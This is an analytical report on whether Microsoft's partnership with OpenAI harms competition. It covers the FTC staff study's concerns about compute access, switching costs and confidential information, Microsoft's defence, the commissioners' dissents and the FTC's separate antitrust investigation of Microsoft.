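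OpenAI still relied heavily on Microsoft after it became free to buy computing elsewhere. In a 2026 document for prospective investors, OpenAI listed Microsoft among its business risks and said Microsoft supplied "a substantial portion of our financing and compute", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Flags Microsoft as a ‘Risk Factor’ Ahead of Potential IPO*.

By June 2026, Microsoft was reducing its dependence on OpenAI by developing advanced models in-house, and it was free to compete with OpenAI directly (Sweezy, 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*).

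## Does the partnership harm competition, and what has the FTC done since?

The public evidence does not settle whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI harms competition. FTC staff described three ways it might, but did not gather the evidence needed to test them. Two of the five commissioners objected to publishing that part of the staff report. Since late 2024, the FTC has been conducting a separate antitrust investigation of Microsoft that covers AI, cloud computing and business software. No complaint was publicly known by early December 2026.

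### Microsoft's defence

Nadella defended the partnership at Davos in January 2024, shortly before the FTC sent its orders. He argued that partnerships were one way to get competition in AI "against players who are vertically integrated", as Mathews (2024) reported in *The FTC's inquiry into Microsoft, Amazon, and Alphabet's AI alliances*. A vertically integrated company owns several stages of its supply chain. Google, for example, designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and develops the Gemini models.

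He also called Microsoft's 2019 investment a "highly risky bet" and said that without it "the incumbents would've been the winners", according to ITPro's *Satya Nadella says Microsoft and OpenAI have a "pro-competition partnership"*. Microsoft was one of the largest incumbents in software and cloud computing, so by "incumbents" he presumably meant its rivals in AI.

When the FTC announced the study, Microsoft corporate vice president Rima Alaily said that partnerships between "independent companies like Microsoft and OpenAI" were promoting competition and speeding up innovation. A year later, she responded to the staff report by telling Bloomberg that the partnership had helped build a highly successful AI start-up and had prompted investment and innovation across the industry, according to All Global News' *FTC Raises Antitrust Concerns Over Microsoft-OpenAI Partnership*.

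Google responded to the study by criticising a competitor. A spokesperson told Mathews that the company hoped the FTC would "shine a bright light" on companies with "a long history of locking-in customers". The spokesperson did not name Microsoft, but Google had made a similar accusation against it in 2023. Feiner (2026) reported in *Microsoft could be the next Big Tech antitrust target* that Google told the FTC Microsoft used its dominance in other areas to give its cloud products "an unearned advantage". Google competes with Azure and had just received an FTC order, so it had good reason to direct attention elsewhere.

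### Access to computing and talent

The cloud providers in the study invest in AI developers and also sell computing to those developers' competitors. FTC staff thought this might give a provider a reason to limit what it sells to anyone but its partner.

Suppose a cloud provider owns a quarter of an AI developer and could earn $100 million by renting chips to a rival developer. If it refuses and the rival's customers move to its partner, the partner earns an extra $500 million. The provider's share of that is worth $125 million, so it gains $25 million by refusing. Without the stake, it would lose $100 million. It would also lose money by refusing if the rival could rent the same chips from another cloud provider.

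A shortage of chips makes it more attractive for a provider to turn away a rival. The provider loses little because it can rent the chips to another customer, while the rival will struggle to find computing elsewhere. On an earnings call in July 2024, Microsoft said "we are constrained on AI capacity" and that this had been true for several quarters.

Private documents that staff reviewed also contained signs of a shortage. One unnamed provider wrote that a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of its scarce chips, which encouraged hoarding. In 2023 a provider wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of computing but couldn't commit to long contracts. Staff did not know whether that had changed since.

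None of this shows that Microsoft turned away a competitor of OpenAI to protect its investment. A provider might turn customers away simply because of a shortage, and Amazon described a similar shortage in October 2024, which it blamed on a lack of chips. The document about start-ups is the closest staff came to evidence of harm, but it may not be Microsoft's, and a provider without AI investments might also prefer large customers with long contracts.

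FTC staff also worried that if OpenAI could buy computing only from Microsoft, other cloud providers would lose the chance to win one of the industry's largest customers and might build less capacity. Smaller developers could then have fewer places to rent from. This concern has weakened since OpenAI became free to use other clouds.

There is less evidence about talent. Staff called it "an open question" whether the partnerships might concentrate skilled AI researchers in a few companies. They pointed to Microsoft's March 2024 deal with the start-up Inflection, whose chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, then became head of Microsoft AI. Google and Amazon made comparable deals with other start-ups. These deals show that large companies badly wanted AI talent, but none of the deals was part of a partnership in the study.

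A more relevant episode came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and Microsoft offered to hire OpenAI's team. Altman's return ended the immediate prospect of such a move, but the offer showed that a cloud provider could be ready to absorb its partner's staff in a crisis.

### Switching costs

Switching costs are the money, time and contractual penalties involved in moving to another cloud provider. Some come from the contract, since an AI developer that has promised to spend billions with one provider has less to spend elsewhere, and exclusivity can rule out a second provider altogether. Staff suggested that developers might accept longer spending commitments than they otherwise would because providers bundle the commitments with investment and computing.

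Switching clouds may also require engineers to rewrite software for the new cloud or a different kind of chip. Amazon's and Google's own AI chips are available only through their clouds, so a developer that relies on those chips must replace them when it changes clouds. Cloud providers may charge "egress fees" for moving data out, which can be high for a company with a lot of training data.

For Microsoft, FTC staff's main example was OpenAI's original move to Azure. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to adapt its services to run on Azure. On 2 December 2020, someone changed OpenAI's public code for GPT-2, an early language model, and labelled the change "move to azure". Staff concluded that the migration was still going on 17 months after the deal, though the gap is closer to 16.

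One code change is weak evidence for how long a whole company took to move. OpenAI may have finished moving its important work much earlier and left the public code for an old model until last. The change was also part of a move to Azure, though leaving could be just as slow. OpenAI runs far more computing now than it did in 2020.

OpenAI has since added other cloud providers, so its switching costs were not high enough to prevent that. But it first needed Microsoft to loosen the contract, and it has promised to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Adding a provider is also easier than leaving Azure.

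### Sensitive information

FTC staff worried that a cloud provider could use its partner's confidential information to improve its own competing models and products. One unnamed provider noted that its partner "continues to feel competitive threat from" it.

Most of the evidence that providers received such information is anonymised. The concern is credible in Microsoft's case because of its publicly known rights to OpenAI's technology and Nadella's November 2023 remark that Microsoft could continue OpenAI's work. But neither shows that Microsoft misused anything.

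What Microsoft learns from OpenAI could help or harm competition. If it learned enough to build better models, customers would gain another strong supplier. But competition would suffer if OpenAI, or start-ups considering similar deals, invested less in research because they expected a partner to copy it. Other cloud providers and AI developers might also fall behind because they lacked a comparable source of information.

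Staff described a second source of information that doesn't depend on a partnership. Microsoft sells access to other companies' models through Azure, and in 2024 it reported nearly 1,700 models in its catalogue. A provider with such a catalogue can see which models customers choose. At least one provider compared the popularity of its own models with that of others and used the results to make business decisions. Microsoft would have much of this information even if it had never invested in OpenAI.

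### How well Microsoft's defence holds up

Nadella's account of the partnership's origins is plausible. Nylen, Sisco and Bass (2025) report in *Trump's FTC moves ahead with broad Microsoft antitrust probe* that OpenAI needed money for computing in 2019, after Elon Musk had withdrawn his backing, and that Microsoft feared it was falling behind Google. Microsoft's own AI work was scattered across several divisions and not producing the results Nadella wanted. The deal probably helped create a strong competitor to Google.

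That does not resolve staff's concerns, which are largely about other companies. The partnership could have strengthened competition with Google while making it harder for a small developer to rent chips. Microsoft did not address that possibility in its public statements.

They also did not explain why the partnership needed exclusivity. Exclusive rights may have persuaded Microsoft to make a risky investment in 2019, in which case OpenAI's later success is partly a benefit of the exclusivity. That argument is weaker for the years after OpenAI succeeded. The companies have kept working together since ending most of the exclusivity, which suggests that by 2026 the partnership could survive without it.

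Alaily's description of the companies as independent has some outside support. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority dropped its inquiry because it found that the deal did not give Microsoft a controlling interest in OpenAI, ITPro reported. However, FTC staff noted that even when companies are separate, some agreements between them "may cross the line into anti-competitive conduct", though partnerships can be preferable to mergers.

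Her claim about investment is harder to assess. In January 2024 Mathews cited figures from PitchBook, a data company, showing that six companies supplied about 44% of the capital going into generative AI. Five had received FTC orders, and Microsoft owned the sixth, GitHub. A great deal of money was going into AI, but the figures don't show how much of it Microsoft's deal prompted. They also suggest that start-ups depended heavily on a few backers.

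Staff acknowledged that they would need facts from companies outside the study to assess the effect on competition. Rival AI developers could say whether Microsoft had refused them computing, made them wait or charged them more than it charged OpenAI. Their accounts would need to be compared with those of other Azure customers, since everyone faced a shortage of computing. Other cloud providers could show whether they had the capacity to serve OpenAI and whether losing its business had changed what they built. Business customers could explain how readily they would switch between OpenAI's products, Microsoft's and those of other companies.

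### How the commissioners responded

The commissioners voted 5-0 to let staff publish the report but disagreed about what it showed. According to the FTC, Khan warned that such partnerships "can create lock-in", leave start-ups without the resources they need to build AI, and expose confidential information in ways that harm competition. Staff were more tentative, mostly writing that the partnerships "could" or "might" have these effects.

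Andrew Ferguson, a Republican commissioner, supported publishing the description of the partnerships but not Section 5, where staff set out their three concerns. In his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), he called that section speculation and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support broad conclusions about the AI industry, or even about the partnerships themselves. He also quoted staff's admission that analysing the effect on competition was beyond the report's scope.

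Ferguson was right that Section 5 doesn't establish harm, but it does contain facts that are not speculative, including Microsoft's comments about capacity. He also wrote in the same statement that AI might be the most significant challenge yet to the dominance of the largest technology companies, and that the FTC must make sure those companies did not control AI innovators to blunt that threat.

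Melissa Holyoak, the other Republican commissioner, joined Ferguson's statement, and he joined hers. In her *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak* (2025), she wrote that the report gave the public a more detailed picture of the partnerships than it had before. She also wanted the FTC to consider whether agreements between cloud providers and AI developers might include terms that led consumer products to restrict free speech, a concern staff had not raised. She did not identify any such term in Microsoft's contract with OpenAI.

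### The separate antitrust investigation

The FTC had opened an antitrust investigation of Microsoft by the time staff published the report. Fortune (2024) reported that in late 2024 the agency sent the company a civil investigative demand, hundreds of pages long, that Khan had approved.

Most of the questions in the demand concerned software licensing, and about a third concerned AI, according to Nylen and colleagues. Bloomberg had seen a copy. The FTC wanted information going back to 2016, including what Microsoft spent on training models and obtaining data. It also asked about Microsoft's data centers, its difficulty finding enough computing power for its customers, and whether profits from its other businesses gave it an edge over other AI companies.

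The questions reflected a concern that Microsoft had cancelled some of its own AI work after investing in OpenAI. If a company stops developing a model because it has invested in a potential competitor, customers lose a potential choice. Microsoft did scale back its internal efforts after putting another $10 billion into OpenAI in 2023. Its contract with OpenAI also appears to have limited Microsoft's pursuit of AGI until October 2025, which may also be relevant.

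Microsoft could reply that its projects were struggling and that backing a stronger team was sensible. The FTC would then have to show that the abandoned work had a realistic chance of becoming a competitive product. Microsoft has since returned to building advanced models of its own, but that doesn't show what it might have built in the meantime.

Nylen and colleagues also reported that the FTC had been investigating whether the companies structured the deal as a partnership to avoid a merger investigation. Buyers must notify US regulators before completing many large acquisitions. Microsoft did not disclose its OpenAI investment to competition regulators in advance, but that alone does not show that it was required to.

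Ferguson became FTC chair under President Trump and continued the investigation. In early 2026 the agency sent demands to at least half a dozen of Microsoft's competitors in business software and cloud computing, according to Bloomberg's *FTC Ratchets Up Microsoft Probe, Queries Rivals on Cloud, AI* (2026). It was looking for evidence that Microsoft makes it harder to use Windows, Office and other products on rival clouds. It also asked how Microsoft bundles AI and security software into these products.

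These demands could supply some of the outside evidence that the study lacked. But the questions reported so far are mainly about Microsoft's licensing and bundling, not its contract with OpenAI. The partnership could still matter to a bundling case, because Microsoft uses OpenAI's models in its Copilot assistant. William Kovacic, a former FTC chair, told Feiner that the references to AI could mean the agency sees AI as part of an illegal tying arrangement, in which a company uses one product to force sales of another.

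Microsoft told Feiner that it was "cooperating fully with the FTC" and that its practices promoted competition. The statement, which she published around the start of June 2026, concerns the antitrust investigation and is not evidence of how Microsoft responded to the Section 6(b) order two years earlier.

No available source shows that the study prompted the investigation, and the timing suggests that it did not. By late November 2024, FTC officials had spent more than a year informally interviewing Microsoft's competitors and business partners, so the interviews must have begun before the agency sent the Section 6(b) orders in January 2024. The two inquiries overlap, however. In the study's third specification, the FTC asked for analyses of how the deal might affect Microsoft's plans for "investment, expansion, retrenchment", which could include any decision to cut its own AI projects.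 Material from the study may have helped investigators, but nobody has reported that it did.

Separately, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October 2026 for records about AI safety incidents, according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). That month, the UK regulator proposed giving Microsoft "strategic market status" in business software, which could lead to new rules on how it bundles its products, according to Reuters' *UK competition regulator targets Microsoft's business software grip* (2026).

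Kovacic thought the FTC's requests to competitors were typical of an investigation's earlier stages. If staff recommend a complaint, the commissioners will vote on it. By mid-2026, the commission had only two members, both Republicans. Feiner noted that they could close the investigation quietly, with no Democratic commissioner to object. The lack of a public announcement therefore doesn't show that the investigation is still active.
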